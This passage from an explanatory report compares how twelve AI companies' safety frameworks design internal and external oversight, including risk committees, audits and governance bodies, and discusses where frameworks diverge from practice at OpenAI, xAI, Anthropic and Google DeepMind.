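| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | Naver 90%, the rest 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | Google DeepMind 10%, the rest 0% |
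| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | Microsoft 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | G42 and NVIDIA 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | G42 90%, the rest 25% or less |

SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, so G42's high scores warrant some caution. The table also shows that the two leading companies rely on different arrangements. OpenAI has a strong committee on paper but has not promised internal auditors to inform it, the weakness Schuett's proposal addresses.

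A company that adopted the best governance practices found among the twelve companies would score 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the low scores may partly reflect the companies' choices, since companies in other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

These figures measure how oversight is designed. OpenAI's 90 per cent rests on a passage in its April 2025 framework saying that its committee can review decisions and demand information, and that the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The score would be the same whether the committee had requested ten delays or none. By September 2026 the committee's authority had changed, but OpenAI had not updated the framework, so the score did not reflect the division of OpenAI into the Foundation and the corporation, or the power that Delaware describes.

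Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the document of test results that its framework had led readers to expect. A company can also score well for promising an external audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise. The reviews Anthropic promises cover whether it follows its procedures, but not whether those procedures keep people safe.

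The documents are still useful, partly because an evaluator can use them to work out what to ask for. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that might review its decisions, and a journalist or legislator could ask what each had done. The later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". That change lowered its score, and it also made the company's internal oversight harder to investigate, because an outsider no longer knows which body's decisions to request.
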